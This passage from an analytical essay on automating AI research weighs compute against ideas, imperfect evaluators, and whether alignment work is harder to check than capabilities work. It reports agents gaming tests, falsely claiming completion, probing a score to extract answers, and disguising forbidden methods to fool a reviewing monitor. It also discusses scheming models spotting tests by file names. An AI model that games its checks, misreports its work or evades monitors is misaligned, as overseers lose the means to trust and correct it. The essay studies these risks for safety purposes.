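None of these studies compares a person steering a base model with an automated loop. The closest comparison comes from a third group of proposals in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, for which Si personally chose 49 machine ideas from the pool the model had ranked. Only 17 of them matched the model's choices. Si's selection received an average overall score of 5.3, compared with 4.9 for the model's selection and 4.7 for the human-written ideas. This suggests that human selection can improve the result, but one person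 made all the choices and the difference between the two machine groups was small. Si also chose among finished proposals from an assistant model, whereas a Loom user chooses repeatedly as the idea develops.

To test this directly, researchers could give several teams of agents the same computing budget and vary only the source of their directions. Some teams would choose their own, some would get directions that researchers wrote unaided, and some would get directions that researchers developed in Loom with a base model. A fourth group could get directions picked at random from the base model's output. If the random directions worked as well as those developed in Loom, the benefit would come from the variety of the model's output, and a program could supply that variety without a person.

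## When ideas become cheap, how much more does a large compute budget buy?

If a program can supply ideas, and even the variety among them, a research group can use the same compute budget to generate ideas and run experiments. A large lab can do more of both than a small group can. How much this widens the gap depends mostly on how much compute a test takes, and then on how much the best idea improves when there are more to choose from.

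### A simple model of tested ideas

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. A small group has 10 researchers and a computing budget of $10,000 a day. A large lab has 200 researchers and $2 million a day. Each researcher thinks of one idea a day. Before automation, an organisation can run out of either ideas or money for tests, so the number it tests per day is the smaller of two limits:

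ideas tested = min(researchers × ideas per researcher, budget / cost per test)

After automation, a machine idea costs $10 and the budget has to cover both the idea and its test:

ideas tested = budget / (cost per idea + cost per test)

Salaries are outside the budget, and the researchers stop contributing ideas of their own.

| Cost per test | Group before | Lab before | Lab's lead before | Group after | Lab after | Lab's lead after |
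|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | 200 | 20:1 | 500 | 100,000 | 200:1 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 200 | 20:1 | 9.9 | 1,980 | 200:1 |
| $5,000 | 2 | 200 | 100:1 | 2 | 399 | 200:1 |
| $50,000 | 0.2 | 40 | 200:1 | 0.2 | 40 | 200:1 |

When a test costs $10, both organisations are at first limited by their supply of ideas. The group could pay for 1,000 tests a day but has only 10 ideas, so the lab's lead equals the ratio of their staff sizes. Once machines supply the ideas, the lead equals the ratio of their budgets. When a test costs $50,000, budgets are the limit from the start. The group can afford one test every five days, and adding $10 to the price of each barely changes that.

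In the rows in between, cheap ideas help only the lab. The lab has $10,000 a day for each researcher and the group has $1,000, so when a test costs between those two amounts, the group is short of compute while the lab is short of ideas. At $1,000 a test, cheap ideas raise the lab's total from 200 tests to almost 2,000, while the group would do slightly better to keep using its own free ideas.

Automation therefore changes the balance between labs only where a shortage of ideas was limiting research. The case for human-steered generation assumes that alignment research is more limited by ideas than capabilities research is. If that is right, automating idea generation increases a compute-rich lab's lead more in alignment than in capabilities. The small group still gains a lot in absolute terms when tests need little compute, since it tests 50 times as many ideas as before.

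### What real tests cost

Some real tests cost less than $10. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. As Cunningham and Shetty (2026) recount in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, the agent tried about 700 changes, at five minutes each, and found about 20 that worked together. These changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11 per cent. At $4 an hour for the processor, the whole search would cost about $230, or 33 cents per test. At the same price, a training run in Anthropic's August study would cost $2.

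Even short experiments can cost far more than the ideas they test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran six long agent searches on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A training run takes less than two minutes, yet experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most searches. METR says its setup was probably inefficient, because the agents always had many processors available and ran many experiments. If ideas account for the other 10 to 30 per cent, making them free would let the same budget cover only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many experiments.

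Changes to the way developers train frontier models are among the most expensive ideas to test. According to METR, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training before the effect of such a change is clear, although smaller runs can give an early indication.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the original papers behind 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to find out how much computing power new training methods have required. About half could have been developed under a limit of eight H100 processors. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older processors. At $4 an hour each, eight H100s cost about $770 a day, which the small group in the model could afford.

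However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, or $96,000 a day. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later checking that a method still helps in larger models. Pretraining research is therefore moving towards the bottom of the table, where easily generated ideas make little difference because the small group can hardly test any of them.

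### How much better is the best of many ideas?

How much a lab's best idea improves when it tests 200 times as many ideas depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. If quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of n ideas improves very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n. It improves much faster under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest.

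The next table compares the two cases for the ideas each organisation can test in a day at $10 a test, assuming it always recognises the best one. The heavy-tailed example is a Pareto distribution in which one idea in 400 is worth at least ten times the average and one in 40,000 at least a hundred times.

| Organisation | Ideas tested | Best idea, normal (standard deviations above average) | Best idea, heavy-tailed (multiples of the average) |
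|---|---|---|---|
| Group before automation | 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Lab before automation | 200 | 2.7 | 12.5 |
| Group after automation | 500 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Lab after automation | 100,000 | 4.4 | 280 |

If the value of ideas is normally distributed, the lead of the lab's best idea over the group's hardly grows, from 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations, even though the lab's lead in the number of ideas tested grows tenfold. The group's best idea after automation is better than the lab's best idea was before. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the value of the best of n ideas grows with the square root of n, so the lab's best idea goes from 4.4 times as valuable as the group's to 14 times.

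The history of language models looks more like the heavy-tailed case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the improvement in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and "Chinchilla" scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The estimate relies on extrapolation, but gains in the smaller-scale NanoGPT speedrun have been similarly uneven. Cunningham and Shetty report that one human invention, an optimiser called Muon, cut training time by 21 per cent, while two contributions made with AI systems saved about 1 per cent each.

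These examples describe ideas people have had, and machine ideas may be distributed differently. If agents mostly produce small improvements, generating 200 times as many won't necessarily yield another transformer. Some problems also have a ceiling. A kernel running at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Once the group gets close to that limit, the lab gains almost nothing from its extra tests, though the same percentage saving is still worth more to the lab.

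### When extra ideas are not really extra

Best-of-n arithmetic assumes that each attempt produces a new idea. But models repeat ideas, as in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, and repetition wastes more of the larger budget. If a model could produce only 5,000 distinct ideas on a problem, all equally likely, the group's 500 attempts would include about 476 of them. The lab's 100,000 attempts would include almost all 5,000, many times over. The lab's lead in distinct ideas would be about 10 to 1, less than it had before automation. If idea quality were normally distributed, its best idea would be only 0.7 standard deviations better than the group's.

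A factory with twice the inputs can make twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same idea is mostly worthless, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, though current AI teams are much less varied than human ones.

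Like Soares, he also points to the limits of parallel work. A larger compute budget allows more lines of research at once, but it can't by itself shorten a line whose steps must happen in order. The model of tested ideas also leaves this out, since it gives the 100,000th test of the day the same value as the first.

Cunningham and Shetty describe a further limit by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low ones quickly but can't reach the high ones. Let λ be the share of apples within its reach, x_A and x_H the amounts spent on agents and people, and r_A and r_H the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The share left on the tree is then

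λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The second term doesn't contain x_A, so spending on agents can't reduce it. Suppose an agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. The most efficient plan is to run the agent until it has picked five-sixths of the apples it can reach, which is a third of all the apples, and then spend the rest of the money on people. A budget 200 times as large doesn't change the stopping point, so any organisation that can afford to reach it should buy the same amount of agent work, and a richer one has more money left for human research.

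This model is deliberately simple, but the METR searches fit its main prediction. METR estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement to the speedrun. Agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the AI model, although METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. A stronger AI model can find harder improvements, so Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to jump with each generation and returns to fall rapidly afterwards.

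### The effect of an imperfect evaluator

An organisation rarely knows the true worth of its ideas. It sees scores, and the idea with the highest score may have been lucky. Let r be the correlation between scores and true worth, where 1 means that the evaluator ranks ideas perfectly and 0 means that its scores are unrelated to their worth. If both follow normal distributions, an idea that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected true worth of r × s. The expected worth of the winner is therefore

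r × (expected maximum of n draws)

With r at 0.5, the lab's best-scoring idea out of 100,000 is 2.2 standard deviations above average instead of 4.4, which is less than the group would get from 500 ideas and a perfect evaluator. A smaller gap between the evaluators can also put the group ahead. If r is 0.9 for the group's evaluator and 0.6 for the lab's, the group's best-scoring idea is 2.7 standard deviations above average and the lab's is 2.6, although the lab tested 200 times as many ideas. At an r of 0.3, the lab would do worse than someone who tested ten ideas with a perfect evaluator.

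METR observed a case where r was close to zero. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress on the speedrun, but when METR retested their final programs, neither was faster than the starting point. Training times vary by chance and the record of a search shows the best score so far, so lucky runs could look like progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their raw scores also overstated the gains.

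Repeating tests reduces this kind of error. If random noise is as large as the real differences between ideas, r is 0.71, and averaging four tests raises it to 0.89. At $10 per idea and $10 per test, the group can then test only 200 ideas a day instead of 500, but the expected worth of its winner rises from 2.1 to 2.5. The expected worth of the lab's winner rises from 3.1 to 3.7.

Testing more ideas is sometimes better than repeating tests of the same ones. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises a 2020 result about companies that test changes to their products. When the quality of ideas is heavy-tailed, a company should test many ideas with small samples instead of a few with large ones. An exceptional idea stands out even in a rough test, so the greater risk is never testing it. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) finds that testing many more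 ideas can also be best when quality is normally distributed, provided that running an extra test has no cost of its own. These results differ from the example above partly because a company can adopt every change that helps, while only the winner counts in the example.

Repeating an experiment also doesn't help when results from small models don't carry over to large ones. The benefits of both innovations that stand out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* depend on scale, so testing them in a small model can give a misleading estimate of their benefit in a large one. A group that can only train small models may have such an idea and fail to recognise its worth.

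A large budget can therefore buy a better evaluator as well as more ideas. The lab in the model could spend half its daily budget on 50,000 ideas with $10 tests and the other half on $50,000 tests of the best 20. The small group would have to save its whole budget for five days to run one $50,000 test. This advantage mostly disappears where small tests predict large-scale results well.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

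In the model of tested ideas, ideas and tests before automation are needed in pairs, so more of one is useless without more of the other. Real researchers can trade one for the other to some extent, since thinking longer lets them discard weak ideas before testing them or design an experiment that needs less compute.

Economists measure this room with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. A lab that wants to do the same amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. Above 1, compute and labour are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. A common formula for research effort F is

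F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is research labour from people or machines, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

The research group Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other in AI research, according to a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in each company's compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute.

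Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies increased their use of it more than proportionally. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they assumed was proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Because frontier models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies' spending still shifted away from labour. This gave a σ of −0.10, which the formula doesn't allow, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

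The practical difference is very large. The table shows how much research effort would grow if an organisation had 100 times as much labour but the same compute or number of experiments, assuming the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight.

| How Whitfill and Wu made the estimate | σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier experiments | about 0 | none |
| Raw compute, with a different price for compute | 0.89 | 7 times |
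| Raw compute, from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 22 times |
| Raw compute, main estimate | 2.58 | 35 times |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but an estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't change σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio shifted over the years, and Whitfill and Wu warn that such a shift could badly distort the estimate for frontier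 experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the results, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. In the meantime, they use spending as a guide. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute's share of spending at about two-thirds, so in a company that minimises its costs, 1 per cent more compute would raise research effort by about two-thirds of 1 per cent. If that share stayed constant, which requires a σ of 1, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would raise research effort by only about 26 per cent.

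### What the estimates mean for a compute-poor group

If σ is well above 1, a group with little compute can make up for some of the experiments it can't run by having its agents study earlier results and choose tests more carefully. Cheap machine labour would then help it even with problems that require a lot of compute. If σ is near zero for frontier experiments, extra ideas about frontier models are almost useless to a group that can't run those experiments. It would do better to choose questions it can answer using small models.

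A high σ doesn't narrow the gap by itself, because the lab can buy machine labour too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (noted by Cunningham and colleagues). Under the formula, if two organisations pay the same prices for labour and compute, the one with 200 times the budget gets 200 times the research effort, whatever σ is. Progress may grow more slowly than effort, though. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising effort to a power of at most 1. If that power were 0.5, 200 times the effort would produce about 14 times the progress.

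Tasks that only people can do would limit the lab more firmly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research an organisation could do with unlimited compute if machines can perform a share α of the tasks:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, L is human labour alone and σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. If machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the maximum is 100 times what the staff could do alone. The group of 10 could then do at most the work of 1,000 researchers, and the lab of 200 the work of 20,000. At that limit the lab's lead is 20 to 1, the ratio of their staff, so compute would no longer add to it. The lab would reach its limit long before the group, and the limit would rise as machines learned to do more of the tasks.

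The lead could instead grow if better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham and colleagues estimate when this feedback would be strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute. On past data, doubling the efficiency of training algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, those points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 per cent.

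They put the recent gain at around 9 per cent per point. This is based on a fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points reported by Anthropic staff, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, the gain has been rising. If it passed the threshold, developers with only slightly better technical skills could end up with far more capable models, and a small group would fall behind even if its share of the world's compute stayed the same. In a METR (2026) note, two of the researchers behind the estimate call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

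## Are alignment ideas harder to check than capabilities ideas?

More tests help a lab only as far as its evaluator can tell good ideas from bad ones. If evaluators are generally worse in alignment than in capabilities research, the same compute will produce less progress in alignment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that alignment evaluators are worse, and that automation could make errors even harder to find.

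### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Jan Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear success criteria, so experts agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can check the answer. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Asking more people won't reveal the mistake if they all tend to make it. Both fields have tasks of every kind:

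| Kind of task | Example from capabilities research | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Does this kernel run faster than the old one? | Does this training method raise the PGR? |
| Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Does the new model write clearer emails? | Did the model help with an obviously harmful request? |
| Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Which untested design deserves a year of work? | Do good results on honesty tests mean that a much more capable model will be honest? |

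Language models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this success may not extend to tasks that are harder to supervise. People can tell good writing from bad, so their feedback is a reliable guide for training. On a hard-to-supervise task, the same kind of training would teach a model to satisfy flawed judges.

### Why alignment research relies on proxies

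Scientists have often misjudged ideas and later corrected the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Psychologists find it harder to test their hypotheses conclusively, so errors can last longer.

Capabilities researchers can usually correct their mistakes by looking at results. Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that it is hard to tell in advance whether a research idea is good, but a good one eventually improves benchmark results or profits. He gives the example of training an AI system to make money. A developer could score it on a simulated trading account, a real one or the value of a whole company. Each measure is closer to the real goal than the one before, but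 also riskier. Even a careless company could probably use the riskiest measure, learn something from the result and survive.

The equivalent for alignment would be to release a superintelligent system and see whether it turned against people. If it did, researchers might not get a second attempt. They therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a system that nobody can safely try out, and that judgement is hard to supervise.

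Proxies have already missed serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

This example also shows that alignment researchers can learn from real failures, as long as the failures are survivable. The disagreement is over how well those lessons apply to more capable models. Griffin asks how much work on today's models has taught researchers about superhuman ones, and whether capabilities will advance smoothly or jump. A commenter on his note replied that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between successive models. If that continues, each lesson only has to apply to a slightly more capable system.

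### How honest agents could produce a false result

Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which each generation of agents helps people align the next. Its main product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. At first, people choose the targets and weigh the evidence. Later, agents invent the measures and write the assessments, while people review the results, much as a funding body reviews the work it funds.

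This programme could fail because a scheming agent sabotages it. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but then people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third danger, that agents with no hidden goals produce a convincing but wrong assessment.

Human researchers make mistakes too, but training an agent on human approval changes which mistakes remain. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, of which 70 are sound, 20 contain errors that reviewers notice and 10 contain errors they miss. The reviewers approve 80 papers. If training teaches the agent to write only papers like those 80, its error rate falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Reviewers will then find no errors, although one paper in eight is still wrong. If the hidden errors also make results look more impressive, training will make them more common.

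Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer who noticed the name could easily change it, but might never check. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test from details that a reviewer wouldn't know to look for.

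Some future solutions may rest on concepts or patterns that people can't follow, which Anthropic calls "alien science". Its researchers can still follow what their agents do, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. They suggest training agents to keep their work legible as it becomes more advanced.

The volume of machine-made research adds to the problem, because reviewers under pressure to read more papers will catch fewer mistakes. A flawed measure can do more damage than a flawed paper. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, people chose the measure, PGR. If agents start to design measures themselves, every method that other agents develop to score well on a bad measure will inherit its faults.

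### What have the agents got past their checkers?

Current models already produce some misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. They admit that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

The agents that worked on the weak-to-strong problem found less obvious shortcuts. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak teacher's labels. On another task, agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

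Testing a method on a different kind of data is a standard way to expose a shortcut, but it didn't work in mathematics and coding because methods that exploited patterns in the training data also scored well on the harder test questions. Limiting how often the agents could submit predictions didn't help either, unless the limit was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

Cheating was less successful in the August study. In 26 of the 39 cases that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the agent retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans, for example by disguising a forbidden method as a permitted one. None of these eight reached the top three for its failure. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents usually revealed their intentions in their written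 reasoning, but it warns that this may not hold for future models.

In these cases, agents exploited gaps in an evaluator, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect. But the tasks had numerical scores, and researchers could look at how an agent had reached a suspicious result, so the cases don't show how often reviewers would miss an error in a fuzzy argument. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure this either, but they suggest giving non-experts a task that only experts can judge, then seeing which errors the non-experts miss and which checking methods help.

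### When ten papers share one assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can still draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. An error in that theory would undermine the evidence from all ten.

Suppose ten papers each report one test, which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes a quarter of the time. Before testing a model, researchers think it is equally likely to be safe or scheming. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 0.25¹⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing all ten. A model that passes them all therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of scheming.

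Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then about 0.1 instead of one in a million. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9 per cent

This probability is almost 100,000 times the estimate that treats the papers as independent. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9 per cent. Passing a single test that didn't depend on the theory, with the same one-in-four pass rate for a scheming model, would cut it to about 2.4 per cent. More research of the same kind is therefore a nearly worthless use of compute at this point.

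Automated research is likely to have more of these hidden connections than human research. The agents may be copies of one model, with the same training data and biases. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled out this possibility becomes unreliable at once.

Reviewers could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents design a few new experiments that capture the lessons of a large body of research. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone, and its success would show how much of the research those experiments had preserved. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer connections to trace.

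Combining evidence is less of a problem in capabilities research. A company with a thousand papers on faster training can combine the methods, train a model and measure the result, without having to work out how the papers' errors are related.

### Checking the work and checking the worker

People often trust work they can't fully check because they trust whoever produced it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. For example, a reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics or by looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

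Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove little. A manager may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. That check is good enough if the manager also has reason to believe the employee is honest.

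Machine-made research may need stricter checks than human research of the same quality, partly because researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work and less evidence that an AI agent is. They can look for such evidence by studying the model's internal workings or by testing how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that training on level 2 would carry over to level 3. The method fails if the model is scheming and behaves well only where it expects people to check.

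Carlsmith also takes some comfort in capabilities research having checking problems. An agent that cheats on coding tests or tells its developers what they want to hear will slow their work on capabilities. The agents that attempted unpublished research for Kirgis and colleagues did badly on both an alignment question and an ordinary machine-learning one. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to find better ways of checking, and alignment researchers could use these methods too.

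He is only partly reassured, however, because a mistake in a safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe, while a failed training run wastes time and money. The commercial solution might also come too late, after developers have automated capabilities research and built much more powerful systems.

How much harder alignment is to check also depends on the kind of alignment research. Carlsmith compares three kinds of work:

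- In what he calls "number-go-up" work, a clear measure either improves or doesn't. Capabilities research has a lot of this, and alignment research has some.
- Normal science involves fuzzier questions, such as what an experiment means, but scientists can make predictions and test them. Much of both fields is like this.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Proposing alignment methods that nobody can test yet is an example.

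He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, and he expects the most trouble there. But he is cautiously optimistic that people could build AI researchers as good as the best human ones without major conceptual advances. Those AI researchers could then run many experiments on ways to check conceptual work. He also says conceptual research might be easier to automate in one respect, because feedback doesn't have to wait for an experiment.

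Bowkis and colleagues are more worried than Carlsmith because even a purely experimental programme ends with a judgement about what the results mean together. Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, but he doubts that people would need much AI help with it at this early stage. The two positions therefore differ mainly on how much of the hardest work people can still do themselves.

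### Can progress on crisp problems help with fuzzy ones?

Anthropic's studies accept much of this diagnosis, and Wen and colleagues expect evaluation to become the bottleneck. Partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks so that they could judge whether a method worked by an objective test rather than by a fallible reviewer.

People still had to choose the tests. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every candidate benchmark before accepting it. They found that audit ratings tended to improve along with benchmark scores, which suggests the two kinds of test measure something in common. But both are proxies, and some failures may have no benchmark because they are rare, new or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have studied them.

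Weak-to-strong training is a more ambitious possible solution. Anthropic suggests that a method that worked across many subjects could train agents to judge fuzzier matters, such as how to plan a research project. The agents would learn from people's imperfect judgements to make better ones. Solving this well-defined problem, which compute can help with, would then produce evaluators for problems that can't yet be scored automatically.

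The difficulty is knowing whether it has worked. Researchers can calculate PGR only because they have the correct answers, and a hard-to-supervise task has none. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over. Nobody can directly measure whether it did without being able to evaluate the real task. The existing methods are also far from general, as the trials on code and in production showed.

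Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them, offers a different approach. In one version, two AI systems debate a question and a person judges a single disputed point instead of the whole argument. This helps if that point is easier to judge than the original question. But some of these points will also be fuzzy, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods also lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

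Even when alignment researchers have a good test, it may be slow, which is why Chen and colleagues think alignment progress could lag behind capabilities. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one test of a failure that takes two days to appear. Some capabilities ideas, such as changes to frontier training, are also slow and expensive to test. Alignment research could become just as expensive if ordinary pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) turned out to produce scheming models. As Carlsmith notes, researchers would then have to experiment with pretraining itself.

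### Two meanings of an advantage for alignment

If alignment research is harder to check, people will remain important in it for longer, but automated research loops will also speed it up less. So an "advantage for alignment" can mean either that a tool for human thinking, such as Loom, helps alignment research more than capabilities research, or that alignment research as a whole, with all its tools, moves faster than capabilities research.

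Suppose a typical project in either field takes 100 hours of human work. An automated research loop can do 90 of those hours of work in capabilities research but only 50 in alignment, working ten times as fast as people. A thinking tool then halves the time people need for the rest.

| | Capabilities project | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| With the loop | 10 + 9 = 19 hours | 50 + 5 = 55 hours |
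| With the loop and the thinking tool | 5 + 9 = 14 hours | 25 + 5 = 30 hours |

Without the loop, the thinking tool doubles the speed of both alignment and capabilities research. Once the loop is running, the tool makes alignment research 1.8 times as fast and capabilities research only 1.4 times as fast. In this example, automation gives the tool an alignment advantage, but alignment projects now take more than twice as long as capabilities projects, when they used to take the same time.

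The arguments about fuzzy tasks mainly support the first kind of advantage. Bowkis and colleagues consider steering a body of research hard to supervise, because someone has to judge which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research is broad enough. Wen and colleagues hope that automating well-defined problems will free researchers for vaguer and riskier work. The August study is evidence against this advantage on problems that already have good benchmarks, because human directions didn't improve the results.

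None of this shows that steering a base model is the right use of people's time. Much of the work left to them is choosing measures and weighing evidence, whereas Loom mainly helps its users produce ideas. It might help them imagine failures that no benchmark covers yet. But users would still have to judge those ideas, because nobody has a better evaluator, and human judgement on hard-to-supervise tasks is unreliable by definition.

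The second kind of advantage depends on how fast each field progresses when it uses all its tools. Google's savings from evolutionary search and Anthropic's gains on alignment benchmarks show that automation can help both fields, but the two results aren't measured on a common scale. The argument that alignment will gain less is based mostly on reasoning about feedback, not on a direct comparison.

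Alignment research can also move more slowly than capabilities research and still be ready in time. As Griffin notes, researchers need to solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. In the example, suppose that each new level takes three capabilities projects, one after another, and that making it safe takes one alignment project. With both tools, the capabilities work takes 42 hours and the alignment work takes 30, so the alignment work finishes first. If the new level took only two capabilities projects, it would arrive after 28 hours, two hours before the alignment work was done.

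## Who can run these loops, and who decides what they work on?

Whether alignment research is ready in time depends partly on how many agents and processors it gets, and a few large companies control most of both. Other groups can run automated research loops, but usually with weaker models and always with far fewer agents.

### What can an outside group run?

Most of the software is free or for sale. Anyone can download ShinkaEvolve or OpenEvolve, and Google sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. An alignment group can also start from the code and data that Anthropic released with its April study of automated alignment researchers.

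The study came from Anthropic's Fellows programme, which uses open-weight models for every project. Anyone can download, run and retrain such models, so an outside group can experiment on the same ones. It can also buy access from Anthropic to the model that ran the agents. Repeating the work would cost about $18,000, less than many universities spend on a single piece of equipment.

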